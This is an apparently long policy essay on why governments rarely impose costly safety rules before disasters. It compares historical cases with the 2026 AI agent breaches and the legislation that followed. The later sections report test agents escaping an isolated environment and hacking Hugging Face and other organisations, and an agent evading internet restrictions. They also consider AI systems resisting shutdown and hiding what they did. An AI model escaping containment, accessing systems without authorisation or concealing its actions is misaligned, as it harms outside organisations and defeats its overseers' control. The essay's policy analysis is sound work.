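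On April 26, 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded, and winds carried radioactive material across much of Europe. About 30 people died within three months, and AI Impacts cites a disputed WHO estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later.

In September, five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two binding conventions. One requires a government to notify other countries of an accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries can request and give help. Governments could act quickly because the Soviet Union was already an IAEA member and the agency's experts had written voluntary guidelines on both subjects before the accident. Without the agency, Cold War rivals would first have had to agree on who should host the talks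 and whose experts to trust.

But neither convention required anyone to make a reactor safer. Notifying neighbouring countries costs little, and a government can limit the help it offers. A convention on plant safety came only in 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing one another's reports. The expensive responses to Chernobyl were national, such as Italy's decision to close its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. After Bhopal, too, the cheap rules came before the expensive ones.

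### Five conditions for an international agreement

Comparisons of Chernobyl with other crises have produced a list of five conditions that make an agreement more likely:

1. An institution with technical expertise and the standing to bring governments together already exists.
2. Everyone can see what caused the harm.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The important governments have compatible political interests.
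5. A workable solution is available.

The table below applies them to four cases:

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Ozone depletion | Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clear attribution | Yes | Yes | Partly, by 1987 | No |
| Cross-border harm | No | Yes | Yes, mostly still to come | Yes |
| Political alignment | Little reason to negotiate | Yes | Yes, by 1987 | No |
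| Available solution | Yes, at home | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Result | No treaty | Two conventions in five months | Binding limits 13 years after the first warning | A treaty without the United States after more than three years of talks |

An institution already existed in all four cases, so having one cannot explain why the results differed, though it probably explains some of the speed of the response to Chernobyl. The lack of cross-border harm explains why Three Mile Island led to no treaty. The same explanation fits Fukushima, which did little harm abroad and led only to a non-binding action plan, even though the IAEA existed and engineers understood the cause.

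Four cases are too few to test five conditions, especially since the conditions overlap. For example, an available solution makes political alignment easier because governments have less to lose. Political alignment is also hard to identify in advance. Once governments have signed a treaty, it is easy to say that their interests must have been compatible.

East Palestine suggests that political alignment also matters most for domestic laws. A federal regulator already existed, investigators had traced the accident to a bearing, the smoke had drifted into a second state, and a bill was ready, but the Senate did not vote on it. "Political alignment" is more useful as a condition if it specifies who could block the rule and what they would lose by it. The railroads and their allies in the Senate could block the rail bill, and the railroads would lose the chance to run trains with one-person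 crews.

### Recombinant DNA: scientists who stopped themselves

Some costly precautions came before any disaster. These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember the warnings that somebody acted on and forget most of the others. But they show what besides a disaster can prompt such precautions.

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a species of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a simple way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, and many laboratories would soon be able to use the method.

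In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and giving them DNA from animal viruses. About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned that agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to one of four levels of laboratory containment. Riskier work also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

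The guidelines were a condition of federal grants, so they did not bind private companies. University laboratories that depended on those grants had little choice but to follow them.

Nobody had fallen ill, but scientists had given a plausible account of how a disaster could happen. They were the people who most wanted to do the experiments, so it was hard to dismiss them as hostile or ignorant. A general pause also solved the problem that manufacturers face with a costly safety device. A laboratory that stopped alone might lose an important discovery to its rivals, but it lost much less if they stopped too. The scientists also had reason to fear that if they did nothing, legislators would write stricter rules.

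The main drawback of the precautions was delay, and there is no good estimate of the total. The experiments named in the letter stopped for seven months before Asilomar, and some had to wait for the guidelines more than a year later. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to copy the human insulin gene had to work in a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contaminated samples ruined the attempt. The company Genentech and its academic partners succeeded first, using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover. Patients could get the resulting insulin from 1982, so in this case the rules may have affected which team succeeded first more than how long patients waited.

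A short delay can be worthwhile even if it removes only a small chance of disaster. If the pause and the guidelines cost $200 million, and an epidemic of engineered bacteria would have done $100 billion of damage, they broke even by removing a 1 in 500 chance of it. No one knows whether the chance was ever that high. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure and signed the letter, later thought the alarm had been a mistake. But in 1974 even the experts could not say how the new organisms would behave.

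NIH began loosening the guidelines in 1979 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. It did so because the evidence about the risk had improved as experience accumulated without any harm.

### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year. In 2000, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1960 would subtract 60 from 00 and get minus 60. Programmers had known about this for decades, but companies didn't start large repairs until the second half of the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the problem between 1995 and 2001, or roughly 1% of one year's national output. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

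A fixed deadline, rather than a disaster, prompted companies to fix the year-2000 computer bug. Unlike the next nuclear accident, the problem had a known date, the end of 1999, so a manager who postponed the work could not hope to retire before it arrived. Companies could also look for failures in advance by setting a test computer's clock forward. Some failures came early, such as when shop tills rejected credit cards that expired in 2000.

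Most of the spending needed no law either, because a bank that repaired its software protected its own business. In Wilson's terms, largely the same companies bore the costs and received the benefits. Regulators added pressure by inspecting banks and requiring listed companies to disclose their preparations. Lawyers warned directors that they might be personally liable for failures.

Very little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs were necessary. The economist John Quiggin, a leading sceptic, pointed out that countries and small organisations that had done much less also had few problems. He thought technicians could safely have waited for many systems to fail and repaired them then.

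Defenders of the spending reply that many countries that did little depended less on computers. Those countries also benefited from corrected software that American and British customers had already demanded and paid for. Some uncorrected faults did cause harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, and the error went unnoticed for months. Waiting for systems to fail has a serious drawback, because a program that gives a wrong answer may appear to be working.

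Both sides could be right about different parts of the spending. Suppose the first $20 billion went on banks, power stations and hospitals and prevented $150 billion of damage, while the other $80 billion went on less important systems and prevented $30 billion. The whole programme would have been worth its $100 billion, but most of the money would have been wasted. The smooth start to 2000 in countries that did little suggests considerable waste, but it does not show how much. Managers in 1997 also knew less than their later critics, because they could often find out whether a system mattered only by inspecting it.

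### Ozone: a cheap ban and then a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a theory that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and industrial cleaning. Nobody had yet measured a loss of ozone and traced it to CFCs, and the industry lobbied against regulation for the next decade.

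The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, acting on a prediction about skin cancer. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, but the ban was cheap because other propellants cost less than CFCs and companies could sell pump sprays or roll-on deodorants instead. Many customers had already stopped buying sprays containing CFCs, and at least one big manufacturer had given them up in 1975. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and cleaning solvents, so regulators left those uses alone, and world production of CFCs later started growing again.

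In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. This "ozone hole" was a warning shot, an event that makes a larger future disaster credible without being that disaster. Few people lived under it, but it showed that ozone could disappear much faster than models had predicted. Its influence on the treaty signed in Montreal in September 1987 is less certain than people often assume. Governments had signed a general convention on ozone two months before the report, and scientists were still arguing about the cause of the hole when negotiators met in Montreal. The results from research aircraft that strongly implicated CFCs came out about two weeks after the signing.

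The Montreal Protocol initially required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that this would eventually cost the United States about $21 billion, and that the benefits, mostly from preventing deaths from skin cancer, would be more than a hundred times as large. At that ratio, the treaty's expected benefits would have exceeded its cost even if the theory that CFCs deplete ozone had been much more likely to be wrong than right.

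A favourable ratio had not persuaded the industry earlier, but its interests had changed by 1987. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had resumed work on substitutes and began to support international limits in 1986. A worldwide limit would stop foreign competitors from selling cheap CFCs to DuPont's customers, and DuPont was better placed than most of them to sell the more expensive replacements. This fits Leone's point that some firms can gain from regulation. The Reagan administration, which usually opposed new regulation, also supported the treaty, partly because Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the scientific evidence.

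The treaty also allowed its members to tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. In 1990, after the scientific evidence had strengthened and substitutes were closer to the market, they agreed to phase out CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. The world has since phased out about 98% of the ozone-depleting substances it used in 1990.

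## The AI incidents of 2026 and the rules that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts code and AI models for other developers. Members of Congress introduced two bills within days of learning about the break-in. California enacted auditing laws in September, and the largest developers paused some of their training. By early December Congress had passed none of the main safety bills, and it was too early to know which responses would last.

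### Unauthorised access, but no mass casualties

OpenAI switched off some safety systems to test how well its AI agents could hack. An agent is a model that works through a long task with little supervision. According to AI Central, a newsletter critical of the large developers, the agents escaped the isolated test environment and operated inside Hugging Face's systems for three days. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, puts the number of agents in the hundreds. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on July 21.

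Other disclosures followed. Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, some of which had taken place months earlier. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

The known harm was unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. In early November, the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that nothing the developers had disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. In a speech on December 2, Senator Bernie Sanders cited recent disruptions to air travel, banking and email as a possible start of "catastrophic breakdowns", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). It is unclear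 what part AI played in those disruptions.

The breach still fits Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event, which includes events that reveal the possibility of future harm. It was sudden and unusual, and most legislators learned about it at the same time as the public.

### Most of the proposals were older than the breach

Governments had for several years been writing rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires them to assess and reduce serious risks. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois developed a law that relies on outside audits.

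Congress had a proposal too. On June 4, about five weeks before the breach, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers who thought that its safety provisions drew on the three states' laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) sets out the main ones:

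- Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.
- They would hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million each per day.
- States could not regulate how companies build AI models for three years.

The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight. Legislators had already described the type of danger that the July agents illustrated, although the breach did far less damage than the definition required.

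These proposals had opponents. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered onerous (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In February 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, was trying to pass a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. A House committee had approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

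Support for regulating AI predated the breach, but the breach gave supporters a concrete example. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in the year in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

### From the first bills to the elections

On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House introduced two bills. One was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had developed from their June draft. It kept the draft's requirements for safety plans, audits and incident reports, with more duties for larger developers, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains.

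The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*, presented it as a response to the breach. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

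Developers started asking for regulation in September. In the second week, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules and dropped its opposition to four California bills. A day later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of them, which set up a system for independent audits of AI companies. The signing came about seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the state could act that quickly partly because the bills already existed. At the end of the week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development. He promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to that of employees.

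In the Senate, the policy window seemed to open and close in the same month. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating it with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would have given developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also have let the government block an unsafe model, subject to a challenge in court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests.

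By September 16, Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026) described the window for action before the November elections as "essentially shut". On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The only AI measure that Congress could plausibly have passed before the elections concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

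On the day the Senate stalemate became public, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. At a Senate hearing on the breach the next day, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal objected that a company could decide to stop being morally bound.

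Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). That figure is hard to interpret because the question combined AI with data centres. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures restricting data centres, so many may have been thinking about water and electricity bills rather than rogue agents.

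### What was pending in early December

Several proposals were competing for attention by then. They differed most in who could stop a dangerous model, and on what grounds:

| Proposal | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep a way to shut systems down, report incidents | Homeland Security, after a serious incident | In a House committee |
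| FRONTIER Act | Safety plans, audits, incident reports | Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
| Senate duty of care | Design models to prevent catastrophes | The government, subject to court challenge | No agreement between the parties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, safety plans, outside reviews, incident reports | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A private draft that members of Congress have seen |
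| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No superintelligence, and a pause in other advanced work | The ban itself | Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January |

Anthropic's draft limits the government's power the most. Its thresholds are nearly the same as the June draft's. The Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model only if the model could foreseeably, and soon, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. The government could act before a disaster happened, but it would have to persuade a judge that one was close, which might be difficult if every known incident had done limited damage.

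Sanders's bill goes furthest in the other direction. It would create a federal AI department, and violators could face decades in prison and the break-up of their companies, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. One of the bill's criteria for superintelligence is the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation, which the July agents had already done.

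The FRONTIER Act's sponsors disagreed about state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from placing new substantive obligations on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes Trahan's office as its source that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. On November 19 Trahan published an outline that would instead keep any state law stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The outline would also add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. His version could weaken safety rules overall if Congress set a lower standard than the states already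 had.

A presidential veto was a bigger obstacle. If every member voted, overriding one would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that only a light-touch law could survive, and welcomes this. There was some basis for a compromise. Cruz said he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the new Congress, according to an Associated Press story carried by WFTV. A bipartisan group of House members had also just formed an AI safety caucus.

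Democrats also had to settle who would write the law. In a November letter, Senator John Hickenlooper complained that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a committee devoted to AI (Hickenlooper, 2026). Chris Van Hollen, who was running to lead the Senate Democrats, supported a joint committee of both chambers, mandatory independent evaluations, and liability for developers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Van Hollen lost to Chuck Schumer on December 1. Some incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel because it would take work away from them.

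Lieu wanted a vote on his kill-switch bill before the old Congress ended on January 3. Otherwise he would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where he would have more influence because House Democrats had elected him to their fourth-highest post. On December 4, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) still described the party's AI plans as something for the following year. Less than five months had passed since OpenAI's disclosure, and the Oil Pollution Act took about seventeen months after the Exxon Valdez spill, so the breach could still lead to a law.

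### Paperwork and lost weeks

The proposals' reporting and auditing requirements mostly take staff time. If a developer assigned 50 people to this work at $400,000 each and bought two audits a year at $10 million each, it would spend $40 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion, but 8% for one that just reaches the $500 million threshold.

Stopping work costs far more. If the larger company expects its next model to add $10 billion a year in revenue, a six-week delay could cost it about $1.2 billion, nearly 30 times its yearly bill for reports and audits. The loss would be smaller if customers bought the model later, and larger if some switched permanently to a rival. The kill-switch bill's largest penalty might therefore be too small to ensure compliance. Fines for defying a shutdown order for six weeks would total $840 million, less than the roughly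 $1.2 billion the company could lose by obeying.

The costliest precautions of 2026 were pauses that no law required. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. After another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved a public release planned for October.

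On November 30 Amodei announced Anthropic's main delay, which put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that Anthropic wanted better security and better alignment, meaning a model that more reliably does what its developers intend. He adds that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

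Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical. Only Anthropic knows when the training would otherwise have begun, and only it decides when its safety work is good enough for training to start. In an October filing before its stock market listing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and it kept releasing new products throughout the autumn. Tech Trenches accepts that a delay took place, since a false statement in such a filing would carry legal risk. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. This suggests investors did not see the delay as a serious loss, but the evidence is weak because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

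In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to turn part of this restraint into law and proposes five elements for the legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems improving AI, and a slower pace of development overall. Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a better one. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. If a developer finished two such models a year, the legally required waits would cover a third to half of the year, though older models could presumably still help with the research.

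The voluntary wait is shorter for the same reason that no manufacturer wants to be the only one fitting a safety device. Only a law would slow Anthropic's American rivals equally. That law would not bind Chinese developers, who Amodei estimates are at most 6 to 12 months behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, published in thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

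### Would the new rules have prevented the breach?

AI Central argues that the main proposals do not address what went wrong in July. Dan Guido, a security specialist it quotes, described the breach as "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". The remedy would be better isolation of test systems, faster repair of weaknesses in the company's own network and stricter procedures for dangerous tests. Legislators have mostly proposed audits, reports and a duty of care instead.

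The criticism is strongest against the kill-switch bill. The bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the July breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not apply to the event that prompted it, which would be a worse mismatch than the effectiveness rule that followed thalidomide.

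Audits could do more than AI Central suggests. An auditor with full access to a developer's systems can check whether the test environment is properly isolated, and an embedded evaluator might question a plan to switch off the safety systems. A law that specified the design of the test environment would soon be outdated. After Three Mile Island and Deepwater Horizon, regulators required better management as well as better equipment, because the same weak management could have caused a different accident. But the FRONTIER Act's auditors would check a company against its own safety plan, so the audits would help prevent accidents during testing only if the plan covered them.

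Liability would address the July breach more directly. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chaired the September hearing, wants developers to be liable for faulty products, as other manufacturers are. He and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill that would make companies liable when their agents hack someone, and Trahan has proposed another. A company in Hugging Face's position could then sue, and developers could choose for themselves the engineering changes that would save them the most in damages. Liability works less well for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer can pay.

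AI Central also claims that the rules protect the largest developers from competition. It argues that legal departments and auditors cost about the same for a small company as for a large one, and that companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that let anyone run a model, have no central organisation in which to embed an evaluator. The argument about evaluators is weak because a company still trains such a model before releasing it. The argument about fixed costs is correct, as the hypothetical $40 million example shows, but most of the bills apply their heaviest duties only to very large companies. The kill-switch bill, for example, covers a system only if training it takes over $100 million of computing. If the operator sells access to others, the bill applies only if the operator also earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

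A uniform federal law might also help smaller firms. Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade association, told a panel on December 1 that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia answered that a three-year freeze on state laws was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

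The large developers are still not neutral advisers. Anthropic wrote a bill under which only a judge could stop its models, and OpenAI supported the California bills only after its own agents had caused a scandal. But before July, legislators in three states and Congress had drafted most of the main elements of the response to the breach, so AI Central goes too far in saying that the companies largely wrote it.

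### Rules that loosened without a disaster

Some AI safety commitments weakened in 2026 before any disaster had happened, so fading memory cannot explain the change.

In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change shows that a voluntary pledge does little to bind a company once keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic delayed its training in November even without the old pledge, but it set the length and conditions of the delay itself.

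In May, Colorado weakened the AI Act it had passed in 2024. xAI and the US Justice Department had challenged the act in court, and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement before any judge had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

The European Union postponed its rules on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives July 27 as the date the delay became law. That was six days after OpenAI's disclosure, too soon for the breach to have influenced the text. The postponed rules concern everyday uses of AI more than agents escaping from a laboratory, and the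 AI Act's separate duties for developers of the most capable models remained in place. Companies that had not yet spent money on compliance gained the most from the delay, as chemical plants did when EPA withdrew requirements before their deadlines.

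## Should large safety costs be imposed on AI before a disaster?

The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody, so governments still have to decide whether to make AI developers bear large safety costs now or wait for stronger evidence of danger. The argument for acting first goes roughly like this:

1. Governments rarely impose large safety costs until a disaster has happened.
2. The first AI disaster could be irreversible, or could unfold too fast for anyone to learn from it and respond.
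3. A government that waits for a disaster may therefore never get a useful chance to act.

The first premise shows only that acting before a disaster is difficult, not that it is right. But it makes the second premise more worrying, because the usual route to strict safety laws, which is to pass them after a catastrophe, might not work for AI.

### Do governments really wait?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, often describes a conversation with the head of a leading AI company, whom he does not name. The executive did not expect governments to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Gardels writes in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* that the executive called this the best case, because otherwise governments would do nothing until a bigger and perhaps irreversible catastrophe. Russell had already told NDTV in February 2026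 that only a disaster that large would jolt world leaders into acting.

This forecast comes secondhand from one anonymous person, although Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl* treats it as the view of the industry's leaders. It is also convenient, since an executive who thinks that no government will act has an excuse to keep racing. Chernobyl is an odd basis for such hopes because the treaties that quickly followed it did not make any reactor safer.

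Governments took some precautions in 2026 without waiting for a disaster. Gilman reports that the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release, because the model had shown alarming hacking abilities in tests. California passed its auditing laws after a breach that had injured nobody. But like the ban on CFCs in spray cans, neither measure imposed a large cost. The suspension lasted only a couple of weeks, and audits cost far less than stopping work.

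Costly and lasting safety mandates are harder to find. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by American state policy committees, found that the reports largely omitted the possibility of slowing or refusing AI. The committees treated the technology as unavoidable, and industry had a disproportionate say in their work. The first premise therefore seems right about mandates that would cost billions of dollars a year.

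### Could the first disaster come too late to learn from?

Learning from disasters can be slow even when each one is limited. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) recounts the example of American steamboats. In April 1838 the boilers of the Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law in July, but it required only "suitable" lifeboats and let each local inspector decide what was safe. In 1852 the wreck of the Henry Clay killed at least 70 people near New York. Congress passed a stricter law 33 days later, with boiler tests and licences for pilots, but enforcement remained local. In 1865 the Sultana, badly overloaded and with a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and probably killed more than 1,700. Congress finally created a national inspection service in 1871.

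It took three laws and 33 years, which was possible only because each explosion destroyed one boat. If an AI system escaped its developers' control, copied itself widely and resisted every attempt to shut it down, people might not get a second try.

Nobody knows how likely it is that limited failures will come before a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 are some evidence that they will, since AI agents broke into other companies' computers well before any of them could threaten a whole country. But limited failures serve as a warning only if people notice them. Daalder points out in *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* that Anthropic found its cases only by going back through its logs after OpenAI's disclosure. A more capable system might hide what it had done.

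The other worry is that AI could advance faster than governments can respond. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that if AI systems took over AI research and progress accelerated sharply, governments that started preparing only when the new capabilities arrived would be too late, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to establish. The Oil Pollution Act had long been debated before the Exxon Valdez spill, yet it still took about seventeen months after the spill to become law. If developers release a new generation of models every six months, nearly three generations would appear in that time.

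Russell adds that the point at which waiting becomes unsafe may come well before anything goes wrong. If, for example, it will take ten years to learn how to control very capable systems and such systems will arrive in six, waiting is already unsafe, even if no accident happens for years. Gardels quotes him as saying that most of the people he talks to think this point has passed. Those people are hardly a representative sample, and nobody can measure either length of time.

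There is also a case for acting early that doesn't depend on an irreversible disaster. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that early design choices will shape how well anyone can govern AI later, as more of the economy's infrastructure comes to rely on it. The nuclear industry learned how expensive it is to change a half-built plant. Similarly, a safety requirement for an AI system could cost far more to meet once hospitals and banks run on the system than while engineers are still designing it.

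### Early rules can guess wrong

Regulators who act before a disaster have to guess how the technology will fail. A wrong guess may commit everyone to a bad design while doing little for safety. It will also delay benefits, and the people who miss out on them will usually never find out.

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, shows how quickly a rule based on a guess can become outdated. The bill would have covered AI models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. Lindsey cites a projection that the price of 10^26 operations would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. At that price, a developer could train a model far above the computing threshold for less than $100 million, and the law would not cover it. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold,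 but not the $100 million threshold.

The computing threshold could also miss capable models. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model using about 3% of the threshold's operations, and it outscored leading models from a few months earlier on one benchmark. An early version of the bill would have covered any model expected to perform as well as those above the threshold, but legislators dropped that clause under political pressure. The AI Kill Switch Act of 2026 also has a $100 million training-cost threshold, so capable models could fall below it as prices drop.

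Lindsey's example of a harmful rule is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865. It required every self-propelled road vehicle to have a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag, and set speed limits of four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons. Carriage operators and railway companies, who did not want the competition, had lobbied for the limits. Much lighter motor cars appeared later and were subject to the same rules until 1896.

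Critics have long claimed that the Act made Britain lose its early lead in cars, though Lindsey does not try to prove this. Petrol cars did not reach the public until the 1880s, so the Act could have held them back for about ten years rather than thirty.

These are good reasons to write early rules carefully, but they do not show that later rules are better. Members of Parliament discussed fatal accidents when they debated the 1865 Act, and the vague steamboat law of 1838 came straight after an explosion. In July 2026, two legislators knew roughly what had gone wrong at OpenAI but still introduced a kill-switch bill that might not have covered it.

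The loss of unseen benefits is the more serious objection. Suppose AI helps to find a treatment that would save 20,000 lives a year, and a mandate delays it by six months. The delay would lead to 10,000 deaths, and the victims would be as impossible to identify as the people a mandate saves by preventing a disaster. Peltzman thought that drug companies were no worse off under the 1962 law, so they had limited reason to speak up for patients waiting for new drugs. But AI developers are well organised and lose revenue whenever a rule holds back a model, so they can be expected to object.

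### The argument over warning shots

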